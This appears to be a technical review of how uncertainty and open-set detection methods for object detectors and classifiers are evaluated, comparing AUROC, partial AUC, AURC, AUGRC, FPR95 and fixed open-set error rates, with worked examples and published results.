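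The test used 150 driving scenes from nuScenes, with 6,019 frames at two frames per second. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side. A road user counted as missed if no detection of the right kind lay within 3 metres of it. By this definition, 918 frames (15.25%) were errors.

The monitor's recall is the share of those error frames on which it raises an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm on a frame without a miss, so f is the false alarm rate. The table shows averages over three training runs.

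| Frames in the window | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.679 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 0.694 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 0.692 | 0.827 |
| 6 | 0.697 | 0.781 |
| 8 | 0.697 | 0.774 |

Among windows of two to eight frames, the false alarm rate at 95% recall varies ten times as much as AUROC. It ranges from 0.774 to 0.827, while the AUROC values lie within 0.005 of one another. Anyone choosing a window by AUROC would therefore conclude that its length hardly matters beyond two frames. Going from one frame to eight lowers the false alarm rate from 0.826 to 0.774, which removes about 265 false alarms across the 5,101 frames that contain no miss.

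The four-frame window has an AUROC 0.013 higher than that of a single frame, but its false alarm rate at 95% recall is no better, so the improvement must be elsewhere on the ROC curve.

Yatbaz and colleagues take the fall from 0.826 to 0.774 as a sign that longer histories help at high recall. They may be right, but the four-frame result breaks the trend. Its standard deviation over the three runs was 0.017, so part of the unevenness could come from training. The runs share test scenes, so the spread between them doesn't show how the figures would change on other roads. The table is stronger evidence that AUROC can miss differences at high recall than that any particular window length is better.

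The best version used only the two earlier layers and four frames. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same version with one frame, and its false alarm rate at 95% recall was 75.9%, compared with 81.8%. An AUROC of 0.704 makes the monitor seem more usable than it is at high recall. It raises false alarms on 24% of good frames at 50% recall, but on 64% at 90% recall and 76% at 95%, so at the two higher recall levels a car that slowed down at every alarm would be slowing down most of the time.

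At 99% recall, every version that Yatbaz and colleagues tested raised false alarms on between 92% and 95% of good frames. Random alarms with the same recall would do so on 99%, so at this setting the monitors barely distinguish good frames from bad ones. The researchers therefore describe TRIM as a lightweight extra signal to combine with other evidence and don't recommend it as a safety mechanism by itself.

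### Averaging over part of the curve

The obvious fix is to average only over the thresholds that matter. Medical statisticians worked on this long before anyone applied it to cars. *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve* (McClish, 1989) suggested numerical integration for the area under part of a curve and derived estimates of its variance, so that researchers could compare two tests over a chosen range. The motive was similar to that in driving. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains that a screening test needs a very low false positive rate because it is given to many healthy people, while a test for a fatal disease may have a slightly higher one if it catches nearly every case.

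The partial AUC up to a limit is the area under the curve between f = 0 and that limit. Dividing it by the limit gives the average share of unknowns that the detector catches over the range. For a limit of 5%:

A: 0.9 × 0.05^(1/9) = 0.65

B: 5 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.13

An uninformative score would get 0.025, so B is better than chance here but far behind A.

The range can also be set on the true positive rate instead of the false positive rate, and *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* defines both versions. If A and B must catch at least 90% of unknowns, the average share of valid inputs accepted over that range is 0.35 for A and 0.81 for B. The winner again depends on the range, but now the developer has to state which error must be rare before calculating anything.

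Measuring the area under only part of the curve can reveal differences in real data that the area under the full curve hides. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparison between a computer system and radiologists who judged whether tumours on mammograms were benign or malignant. The researchers who made the comparison considered a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so they looked only at the region where the test catches at least 90% of cancers. The computer was significantly better in that region (p = 0.03), but the difference over the full curve was not significant (p = 0.21).

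A partial area is still an average, though, so it can hide differences within its range. With a limit of 20%, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.50. But at f = 20%, B catches every unknown and A misses 16% of them. A developer who plans to run at 20% and chooses by partial area would pick the wrong detector. Something similar happened when McClish compared brain scans read with and without the patient's clinical history. According to Carrington and colleagues, the two curves differed significantly at a false positive rate of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

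A researcher can also try several ranges and report the most flattering result. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that the result can depend strongly on the range and that comparisons of partial areas may lack statistical power. Developers can reduce both problems by fixing the range in advance, based on an analysis of costs, and collecting enough test data for it.

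Carrington and colleagues object that the usual partial area averages the share of positives caught and uses the negatives only to mark where the range begins and ends. Their alternative adds the area to the right of the same piece of curve and halves the sum. If the whole curve is cut into pieces, the values for the pieces add up to the full AUROC. This makes the measure easier to relate to AUROC, but evaluators still have to choose a range.

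### Including the model's own accuracy

AUROC and its partial versions measure how well a score separates good predictions from bad ones, but not how many predictions are bad. For a classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is low, researchers often use AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. AURC averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

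*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC can favour a system that is worse in every respect AURC is supposed to measure. In an invented example with the same problem, two classifiers each make 20 predictions, ranked from most to least confident.

| | Ranks of the wrong predictions | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
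|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| Y | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 80% | 0.44 | 0.166 | 0.110 |

X makes fewer mistakes and ranks them better. Y's ranking is worse than chance. Yet Y has the lower, and so supposedly better, AURC.

The cause is X's one confident mistake. The selective risk is 100% when the system accepts only its most confident prediction, 50% when it accepts two, 33% when it accepts three, and so on. The average gives these high values at very low coverage the same weight as all the others. The single mistake at rank 1 accounts for 0.180 of X's 0.188.

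*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives a general rule for how much each mistake counts in AURC. If a share G of all predictions has lower confidence than a given mistake, that mistake has a weight of −ln(1 − G). The weight is 0.69 for a mistake of median confidence and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit as G approaches 1.

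Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, as a replacement. It divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all predictions, rather than by the number of accepted predictions. This generalized risk is the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. It equals the Residual Hazard in Guerin and colleagues' simplest scoring, so AUGRC is the average Residual Hazard over all levels of coverage. A mistake's weight is now G, so the most confident mistake has only about twice the weight of one in the middle of the confidence ranking.

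AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy (acc) and to the AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

AUGRC is half the probability that, of two predictions drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. AUGRC always falls when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed, which is not true of AURC. In the table, X has a much better AUGRC than Y.

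Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with the corrected metric, AUGRC, changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one method had better accuracy and better ranking than another but a worse AURC, largely because of a few high-confidence mistakes out of 446. The researchers found that the images behind such mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled.

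That finding supports AUGRC for benchmarks with noisy labels. It is less clear that a safety engineer should give confident mistakes so little extra weight. If the labels are right, a confident mistake is the worst kind, because no usable threshold will filter it out. AURC penalizes it heavily, but the size of the penalty comes from a logarithm and does not depend on the harm the mistake would cause.

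Neither measure solves the problem of A and B. Suppose A and B are used to detect the mistakes of a classifier that is right 95% of the time, with those mistakes taking the place of the unknowns. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC, which are the same for both, so both have an AUGRC of 0.006. AURC is about 0.010 for A and 0.007 for B, so it favors B however serious each kind of error is, even when the required slope is 10 and only A is worth using. AUTC, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed to account for how far apart the scores lie, also averages over thresholds. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant, but this would again require choosing a range.

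### When AUROC is the right measure

One advantage of averaging over thresholds, which critics of AUROC sometimes overlook, is that nobody has to choose a threshold. A researcher who invents a new uncertainty score may not know whether it will be used in a car, a warehouse or a hospital, each of which would need a different operating point. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for this situation. When nobody knows how much harm each kind of error will do, there is no reason to weight one correction in the ranking more than another, so AUROC, which weights them all equally, is a sensible default.

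A single operating point can also mislead. Traub and colleagues argue that a score at one threshold is useful for describing a particular application but is a poor guide to a method's general ability. For example, testing A and B only at f = 16% would show that they catch the same share of unknowns, but not the large differences between them at lower and higher values of f.

AUROC also doesn't depend on prevalence, so it can be used to compare results from test sets with different shares of unknowns. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, examined 18 measures in 156 simulated data scenarios, using five kinds of model and a random guesser. The scenarios differed in prevalence but had the same sample size and relationships between variables. AUROC varied least, both in its values for individual models and in its ranking of them. Li attributes this consistency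 to AUROC's use of all thresholds.

This is a good argument against accuracy and other measures that drift with prevalence, but a weaker one against fixing an error rate, because the share of unknowns caught at f = 1% doesn't depend on prevalence either. None of Li's 18 measures fixes one error rate and reports the other, so the study doesn't test that alternative. A measure can also be steady while describing something the user doesn't need. A and B would keep their AUROC of 0.90 at any prevalence, but the choice between them would change with prevalence. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early oesophageal cancer, similarly notes that AUROC alone doesn't show how much work false positives would create in a clinic.

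The statistical advantage is more substantial. AUROC uses every pair of a valid input and an unknown. The share caught at f = 1% usually has a larger sampling error, because its threshold depends only on the lowest-scoring 1% of valid inputs, or ten out of 1,000. A small test set may therefore give a good estimate of AUROC but a poor estimate of performance at the false-alarm rates a car would use. That is a reason to collect more data at those rates, since a precise average over other thresholds doesn't measure performance there. AUROC also isn't always better at detecting differences. In the mammogram study, the difference was concentrated at high sensitivity, and the partial area detected it when AUROC did not.

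A single number also saves a lot of work when there are many candidates to compare. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) describes how researchers use AUROC to narrow hundreds of possible disease markers down to a handful, then compare their full curves. But the first step can discard the wrong candidates. Suppose a third detector, C, rejects f^(1/4) of unknowns. Its AUROC is 0.80, so a cut-off of 0.85 would eliminate it and keep B. At f = 1%, however, C rejects 32% of unknowns, more than six times as many as B.

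McDermott and colleagues prefer AUROC to the area under the precision-recall curve for applications such as cancer screening, where missed cases are especially harmful. The area under the precision-recall curve gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest scores. AUROC may well be the better of the two for screening, but it may still fail to distinguish a detector that needs 63% false rejections from one that needs 19%.

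If one detector catches more unknowns than another at every false rejection rate f, it also has the larger AUROC, so AUROC ranks the two correctly however missed unknowns are weighted against false rejections. Plotting both curves shows whether one lies above the other throughout. A logarithmic horizontal axis helps, because a linear one squeezes everything below f = 1% into a hundredth of the width. If the curves cross, as A's and B's do at f = 16%, the developer has to work out which side of the crossing the system will run on.

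## Rejecting unknown objects at a fixed error rate

In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported acceptance rates for object detectors at fixed OSRs of 5%, 10% and 20%. They chose these rates because open-set errors have to be rare in safety-critical applications. They also introduced an uncertainty score, GMM-Det, which did particularly well at 5% OSR.

### Test images with labelled unknowns

An evaluator needs labels on the unknown objects to count open-set errors, but most detection datasets label only their own classes. If a detector puts a wrong box on an unlabelled object, the evaluator can't tell whether the object counts as unknown or was part of the background in the training photographs.

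Miller and colleagues solved this by hiding some of a dataset's own classes:

1. Divide the labelled classes into known and unknown ones.
2. Remove every training and validation image that contains an object of an unknown class, and train the detector on the rest.
3. Test the detector on the original test images, which still have labels for both groups.

Step 2 has to remove whole images, because deleting only the labels on the sheep would train the detector to treat sheep as background.

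Removing every image that contains an unknown class also removes training examples of the known classes. If "person" is an unknown class and "handbag" a known one, removing every photograph of a person also removes most of the handbags. The researchers therefore recommend that the fraction of examples each known class keeps be at least the fraction of all classes that are known. With 15 known classes out of 20, each known class would keep at least 75% of its examples. They note that this isn't always achievable.

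They applied the procedure to two standard photo collections. In Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, they treated the first 15 as known and the last five (potted plants, sheep, sofas, trains and TV monitors) as unknown. They split the 80 classes of COCO, a larger collection, into 50 known and 30 unknown. COCO's last 30 classes are mostly food, furniture and household goods, and its vehicles and traffic signs all come earlier, so the COCO results are more relevant to a kitchen robot than to a car.

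The third test set, iCubWorld Transformations, contains images that a humanoid robot recorded while a person held objects up to it. It has too few labelled images to train a detector, so the researchers trained on all of COCO and tested on 6,000 iCubWorld images. The known objects included mugs, books, flowers and bottles, and the unknown ones were wallets, pencil cases, hair clips and sprayers. This test is less strict than the other two because the researchers did not remove COCO photographs with unknown objects, such as wallets, in the background. The detectors may therefore have learned to ignore some of these objects during training.

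On all three sets, the researchers sorted detections into the correct detections, open-set errors and closed-set errors described at the start. Closed-set errors count towards neither the acceptance rate nor OSR, so accepting every misclassified cow and every box around empty road would change neither. To cover those errors, the researchers also reported mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds all the known objects and produces few wrong boxes.

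### How GMM-Det works

GMM-Det uses a detection's logits instead of its confidences, because normalising the logits discards information. Suppose a detector has two classes, cow and horse, and normalises with softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5 for cow and −5 for horse give a confidence of more than 99.99% in "cow". Logits of −1 and −11 give the same confidence, because the difference is again 10. If real cows always produce logits near (5, −5), the second detection is suspicious, but only its logits show this.

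The first step is to make the known classes easier to recognise by their logits. During training, an extra term called the anchor loss pulls each object's logits towards a fixed point for its class. The point for the first class is (α, −α, …, −α), where α is a positive number, and every other class likewise has α in its own position and −α elsewhere. If l is the object's vector of logits and c the fixed point for its true class, the detector minimises:

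usual classification loss + λ × (distance between l and c)

The weight λ sets how strongly the logits are pulled together. The researchers used 0.1 for VOC and 0.05 for COCO, and they advise lowering it if the detector becomes less accurate.

After training, they fit a Gaussian mixture model (GMM) to the logits of each known class. A GMM is a weighted sum of several bell-shaped distributions, called components, so it can represent a class whose logits form several clusters. They fit it only to training detections with an overlap of at least 0.6 with the true box and a confidence of at least 0.7 in the true class.

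They had to choose the number of components without using any unknown objects. They used known objects that the detector had misclassified as stand-ins, and picked the number that best separated these from correct detections.

At run time, GMM-Det calculates how likely a new detection's logits are under each class's model:

log-likelihood for class i = log Σⱼ πᵢⱼ N(l; μᵢⱼ, Σᵢⱼ)

Here N is the normal density, and πᵢⱼ, μᵢⱼ and Σᵢⱼ are the weight, mean and covariance of component j. The system rejects a detection if its log-likelihood is below the threshold for every known class. It accepts a detection that fits any one class, even if that class differs from the detection's label. When the fitted class and the label differed, the detection was wrong 75% to 97% of the time, but GMM-Det doesn't use this mismatch.

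The tests give some support to both the mixtures and the anchor loss, though less to the anchor loss. A single round Gaussian per class did clearly worse than a mixture, although the same group had earlier found one sufficient for whole images. Without the anchor loss, the mixtures sometimes separated errors slightly better, but they needed 14 or 11 components instead of five or six. Their performance also varied more with the number of components, by up to 4.1% compared with 1.6%. The researchers used AUROC both to choose the components and to compare the results, so these tests don't show how much each part helps at 5% OSR.

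### Acceptance at 5%, 10% and 20% OSR

Miller and colleagues tested GMM-Det on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them, and on RetinaNet, which does both in one pass. They compared it with three alternatives:

- the standard detector
- an ensemble, which merges the detections of five detectors trained from different random starting points
- BayesOD, which runs one network ten times with random parts switched off and merges the overlapping boxes statistically

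They tested BayesOD only with RetinaNet, because switching off parts of Faster R-CNN can badly damage its accuracy. Each alternative appears twice, once with its highest class confidence as the uncertainty score and once with the entropy of its confidences. These are the results on VOC:

| Detector and score | AUROC | Acceptance at 5% OSR | At 10% OSR | At 20% OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, confidence | 0.861 | 47.2% | 61.7% | 75.6% |
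| Faster R-CNN, entropy | 0.874 | 48.7% | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, ensemble confidence | 0.870 | 53.8% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, ensemble entropy | 0.879 | 55.0% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, GMM-Det | 0.931 | 70.2% | 79.1% | 89.0% |
| RetinaNet, confidence | 0.818 | 31.8% | 48.6% | 67.3% |
| RetinaNet, entropy | 0.814 | 22.2% | 40.0% | 65.8% |
| RetinaNet, ensemble confidence | 0.830 | 34.8% | 51.9% | 71.1% |
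| RetinaNet, ensemble entropy | 0.797 | 21.7% | 33.3% | 64.6% |
| RetinaNet, BayesOD confidence | 0.844 | 41.8% | 58.4% | 73.9% |
| RetinaNet, BayesOD entropy | 0.782 | 27.5% | 44.3% | 62.2% |
| RetinaNet, GMM-Det | 0.873 | 53.1% | 64.2% | 77.5% |

With Faster R-CNN, replacing confidence with GMM-Det raises AUROC from 0.861 to 0.931. Acceptance rises by 13 percentage points at 20% OSR and by 23 points at the stricter 5% OSR.

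RetinaNet's confidence and entropy scores have similar AUROCs (0.818 and 0.814), but at 5% OSR confidence keeps 31.8% of correct detections and entropy keeps only 22.2%. BayesOD's entropy has a lower AUROC than the standard detector's entropy (0.782 against 0.814) but keeps more correct detections at 5% OSR (27.5% against 22.2%). At 20% OSR the standard detector's entropy keeps more, so the two curves cross between 10% and 20% OSR.

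AUROC and acceptance at 5% OSR rank only 12 of 63 pairs of scores in opposite order. This count covers both detectors and all three datasets but leaves out pairs that include GMM-Det. Nine of the 12 reversals are on iCubWorld, where the differences are mostly small, and none is on COCO. The published results have no error margins, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

GMM-Det itself came first on every dataset by every one of these measures, so choosing by AUROC would have led to the same winner. Its lead at 5% OSR was smallest on COCO and largest on iCubWorld:

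| | Best alternative at 5% OSR | GMM-Det at 5% OSR |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 60.0% | 69.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, iCubWorld | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| RetinaNet, VOC | 41.8% | 53.1% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 58.0% | 68.2% |
| RetinaNet, iCubWorld | 35.5% | 57.3% |

GMM-Det was also much faster than the methods that run a network several times. RetinaNet took 44 milliseconds per image by itself, 51 with GMM-Det, 217 as an ensemble and 357 with BayesOD. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers about one metre in 51 milliseconds and about seven metres in 357.

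### Five per cent of how many errors?

OSR is a share of each detector's own open-set errors, so two detectors with the same OSR can accept very different numbers of errors. For example, both can keep 70% of their correct detections at 5% OSR while one accepts 50 of its 1,000 open-set errors and the other accepts 200 of its 4,000.

A detector can even improve its result by making more errors, as long as they are easy to reject. At 5% OSR, the invented detector from the first section accepted one of its 20 open-set errors and kept 60% of its correct detections. Suppose its developer lowers the first cut-off, which discards low-confidence boxes, and this adds 60 open-set errors, all with scores below 0.3. Now 5% OSR allows four errors out of 80, so the threshold can drop from 0.9 to 0.8, and the acceptance rate for correct detections rises to 85%. The score is no better at separating correct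 detections from errors among the original detections, and the system now accepts four errors instead of one. The added errors also raise AUROC from 0.88 to 0.97.

This matters for the comparison above because the methods don't all score the same detections. GMM-Det retrains the detector, while ensembles and BayesOD merge boxes from several runs, so each method has its own set of errors. The absolute counts from Miller and colleagues avoid this problem. If the system may accept at most 100 open-set errors on the COCO test images, GMM-Det keeps 1,720 more correct detections than the standard Faster R-CNN and 3,797 more than the standard RetinaNet. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from having more easy errors.

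Methods can still rank differently when compared at the same number of errors. To measure mAP on images with unknown objects, the researchers set each method's threshold to accept as many open-set errors as the standard detector does at 20% OSR. With RetinaNet on VOC, BayesOD had an mAP of 59.2 and GMM-Det 56.5, although GMM-Det had the higher acceptance rate at 20% OSR. BayesOD also led on images without unknown objects, 80.2 to 78.3, so its lead may come from being better at finding known objects. GMM-Det had the highest mAP on images with unknown objects in the other three combinations of detector and dataset.

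A limit of 100 errors is meaningful only for a particular set of images, because a larger set would contain more unknown objects to get wrong. Montoya and colleagues propose dividing the number of open-set errors by the number of labelled unknown objects, which is the same for every detector tested on those images. If the images contained 10,000 unknown objects, the two detectors that accept 50 and 200 errors would score 0.5% and 2%. But a detector could also get a low score by overlooking most of the unknown objects, so reporting how many it found is also useful.

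### How strict is 5%?

Even GMM-Det rejects between 30% and 47% of correct detections at 5% OSR, depending on the detector and dataset. A robot that slowed down after every rejection would often slow down for objects it had recognised correctly. A robot that deleted rejected detections would lose those objects from its view of the scene, although it might recover some from later images.

Even with these losses, it would accept one in 20 open-set errors. Miller and colleagues don't report acceptance at 1% OSR or lower, where the losses would be at least as large.

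The slope formula shows when the stricter setting is worth this loss. With GMM-Det on Faster R-CNN and VOC, tightening the threshold from 10% to 5% OSR rejects another 5% of the open-set errors and another 8.9% of the correct detections, a slope of 0.56. If one detection in 1,000 is an open-set error, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only when a miss is at least about 1,800 times as bad as a needless rejection. With plain confidence, the same step rejects another 14.5% of the correct detections, so a miss would have to be about 2,900 times as bad. A better score therefore justifies a strict threshold in more applications.

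All these results use thresholds set from the test errors themselves, which a developer wouldn't have in advance. If a developer has no sample of unknown objects, the researchers recommend setting the threshold on misclassified known objects.

### What newer detector papers report

Later researchers adopted the mixture models more readily than the measure. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) fits one mixture to each known class but sets the threshold at the lowest likelihood in that class's training data. The system would then reject none of those training examples, which limits false rejections but leaves OSR uncontrolled. *Wasserstein Distance-based Expansion of Low-Density Latent Regions for Unknown Class Detection* (2024) argues that fitting the mixtures is complex and that confident open-set errors remain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic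 Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) uses mixtures to help find unknown objects in laser scans, with an AUROC of 0.911 and an FPR95 of 40.1%.

Miller and two of her co-authors also changed measures in *SAFE*, written with Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022). *SAFE* trains a small network to tell a detector's internal features for ordinary objects from those for artificially disturbed ones. It reports AUROC and FPR95, following the benchmark that came with VOS, a method that trains detectors on synthetic outliers. Wilson and colleagues consider FPR95 the better guide to how a deployed system will perform. The benchmark uses ODIN's version of FPR95, which SAFE lowered from 48.3% to 17.7% in one test. That is a large improvement, but it was measured at the opposite end of the curve from 5% OSR.

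Detector papers from 2026 still use AUROC and FPR95. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses a large pretrained image model to check detections. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) introduces PLUM, a score that measures how far a detection's internal features lie from those of the known classes. With VOC as the familiar data and OpenImages as the source of unknowns, PLUM has the higher AUROC (0.945 against SAFE's 0.907), but SAFE has the better FPR95 (24.0% against 29.3%).

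Neither figure gives the acceptance rate at 5% OSR, but together they limit it. Call that acceptance rate a. The ROC curve can't be higher than a before 5% OSR, or higher than 0.95 before it reaches FPR95. When FPR95 is above 5%, the area missing above the curve must therefore satisfy:

1 − AUROC ≥ 0.05 × (1 − a) + 0.05 × (FPR95 − 0.05)

PLUM's best result, on the driving dataset BDD100K with unknowns from OpenImages, is an AUROC of 0.975 and an FPR95 of 13.9%. By this formula, a is between 59% and 95%. On VOC with unknowns from COCO, the AUROC is 0.915 and the FPR95 is 44.2%, so a could be anywhere from 0 to 95%, and PLUM could be excellent or useless at 5% OSR. Lee and colleagues could calculate a for that test from the scores they already have, since it includes 1,216 detections on unfamiliar images, and 5% of those is about 61.

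Their paper also shows that a fixed rate can hide large differences between objects. They set a single threshold meant to reject 5% of valid detections, then grouped the boxes by size and by whether they touched the edge of the image. On BDD100K, the false rejection rate ranged from 0% in one group to 36.6% in another. Small boxes and boxes at the edge were the main problem, which in a driving scene include distant cars and people stepping into view. PLUM compares each box only with known objects in the same group, which narrowed the range to 2.6–5.8%. An OSR of 5% is also an average, so it could be much higher for some sizes of object.

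### Fixed rates for whole images

*Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) reports the Outlier Exposure version of FPR95, the whole-image counterpart of acceptance at 5% OSR. Its experiments use six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four (frogs, horses, ships and trucks) as unknown.

For CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, Bhatti and colleagues found nearly the same AUROC with a distance-based score (0.877) and an energy score calculated from the logits (0.875). But at the threshold that rejects 95% of unknowns, the distance-based score also rejected 51.8% of known images, while the energy score rejected 37.6%, the lowest rate in the study. With ResNet-50, an older network, every score rejected at least 84% of known images. CLIP has an advantage here because its training images almost certainly included trucks and horses, which were unknown only to the small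 classifier trained on top of it.

Other researchers have criticised AUROC for ignoring whether an accepted image gets the right label. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) discourages using AUROC and plots the share of known images that are accepted and correctly labelled against the share of unknowns accepted. *GHOST* (2025) uses the same curve but fixes the accuracy on known images and reports the lowest share of unknowns a classifier must accept to maintain it.

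*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines the height of this curve where the system accepts 5% of unknowns, and describes 5% as a standard threshold for safety-critical applications. Its main results tables instead give accuracy, AUROC and the area under the whole curve, but the paper also plots the curves, so a reader can estimate the value at 5%.

### Counting errors and missed objects

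Some detector papers use neither a fixed OSR nor FPR95. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), for example, reports Wilderness Impact, which measures how much unknown objects reduce a detector's precision, and the total number of open-set errors.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) reject AUROC and FPR95 for a different reason in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. Their street scenes contain known and unknown objects in the same image, and they want to know whether a detector finds the unknown ones at all. They inserted artificial objects into training images and trained the detector to find them as an extra class.

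In a test set with 557 real road obstacles, their detector found 474 and made 471 false detections. A detector trained only on known classes found 142, and one trained with VOS, the method whose benchmark the SAFE and PLUM papers use, found 16. An OSR or FPR95 calculated from the VOS detector's boxes would leave out the 541 obstacles it missed.

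## Measures that depend on how common unknown objects are

The street-scene detector at the end of the previous section found 474 road obstacles and made 471 false detections, so its precision, the share of its detections that were right, was about half. Unlike rejection rates and AUROC, precision depends on how many obstacles the test contains. On a motorway with one obstacle every thousand kilometres, the same detector would still make false detections between obstacles, and almost none of its detections would be right.

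### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a monitor checks a million inputs, of which 1 in 10,000 is unknown. It rejects 95% of the unknown inputs and 1% of the valid ones, and every rejection raises an alarm.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown inputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Valid inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The monitor raises 10,094 alarms and 95 of them are right, a precision of 0.9%. With π as the prevalence of unknowns, R as the share of unknowns rejected and F as the false rejection rate:

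precision of alarms = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The ratio of right alarms to false ones has a simpler form:

right alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × R / F

For half the alarms to be right, this ratio has to be 1, so R has to be about 10,000 times F. Catching more unknowns hardly helps, because R is already close to its maximum. Even a monitor that caught all 100 would have a precision of only 1%. The false rejection rate has to fall instead, from 1% to about 0.01%.

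The two invented detectors both have an AUROC of 0.90, but only Detector A reaches the required ratio. It does so at a false rejection rate of 0.003%, where it still catches 32% of unknowns. Detector B is never more than five times as likely to reject an unknown as a valid input, so at this prevalence at most one in 2,000 of its alarms would be right.

A monitor with low precision can still be worth using. The monitor in the table prevents 95 misses but causes 9,999 needless rejections, so it is better than no monitor if a miss is more than about 105 times as bad as a needless rejection.

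"Precision" also depends on which group counts as positive. The monitor accepts 989,906 inputs, and all but five are valid, so its precision is 99.9995% if valid inputs count as positive. Accepting every input would already give 99.99%. If unknown objects count as positive instead, the same monitor at the same threshold has a precision of 0.9%.

### Open-set measures on a small example

Some detectors have an extra "unknown" label. They can label an unknown object correctly as "unknown", give it a known label or miss it. Researchers use several measures to count these outcomes:

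- Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) is the number of boxes that give an unknown object a known label.
- Normalised open-set error (nOSE) is A-OSE divided by the number of labelled unknown objects.
- Wilderness Impact (WI) is the precision of known-class detections without unknown objects, divided by their precision with unknown objects, minus one.
- Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and labels "unknown".
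- Unknown precision is the share of boxes labelled "unknown" that really are on unknown objects.

*Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) shows that WI equals A-OSE divided by the number of known-class detections, right or wrong, that the detector makes when no unknown objects are present. By convention, researchers calculate WI at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects.

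Suppose a test contains 100 known and 10 unknown objects. The detector labels 80 of the known objects correctly and makes 20 closed-set errors, so its precision without unknowns is 80%. It gives three of the unknown objects a known label, labels four "unknown" and misses three. It also puts the "unknown" label on a pedestrian, who belongs to a known class, and on a shadow.

A-OSE is 3 and nOSE is 30%. The three errors lower the precision of known-class detections to 80/103 (77.7%), and WI is 3/100 (3%). Unknown recall is 40%, and unknown precision is 4/6 (67%).

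Average precision (AP) for unknowns also takes the detector's confidence into account. The evaluator ranks the six "unknown" boxes from most to least confident. Say the order is right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right. The precision down to each right box is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. The evaluator adds these four values and divides by all ten unknown objects, so the six that never got an "unknown" label count as zero. The AP is 34%. (Some benchmarks smooth the curve first, which changes the number slightly.)

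The next table adds two variations. One doubles the number of unknown objects, and the other keeps the original ten but includes ten times as many known objects and background scenes. The detector behaves the same way throughout.

| Measure | 100 known, 10 unknown | 100 known, 20 unknown | 1,000 known, 10 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OSE | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| WI | 3% | 6% | 0.3% |
| nOSE | 30% | 30% | 30% |
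| Unknown recall | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Unknown precision | 67% | 80% | 17% |
| AP for unknowns | 34% | 36% | 24% |

Only nOSE and unknown recall stay the same, because both divide one count of unknown objects by another. A-OSE depends on the number of unknown objects in the test, and WI depends on the ratio of unknown to known objects. Doubling the unknowns makes WI look worse and unknown precision look better, although the detector hasn't changed. AP changes less than unknown precision because the two most confident boxes are right in every version. AP cannot exceed unknown recall, which is 40% here.

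### One kind of error at one threshold

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani object that A-OSE and WI cover only one kind of error, labelling an unknown object as a known class. The pedestrian labelled "unknown" affects neither measure. WI is computed at 80% recall, and its value is the same whether the detector missed the remaining 20% of known objects or labelled them unknown.

Both measures also describe a detector at only one confidence threshold. Earlier studies counted A-OSE over all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.05. The papers didn't state this setting clearly, so Hosoya and colleagues confirmed it from published code. When they plotted A-OSE and WI over the whole range of thresholds, the ranking of the detectors changed with the threshold.

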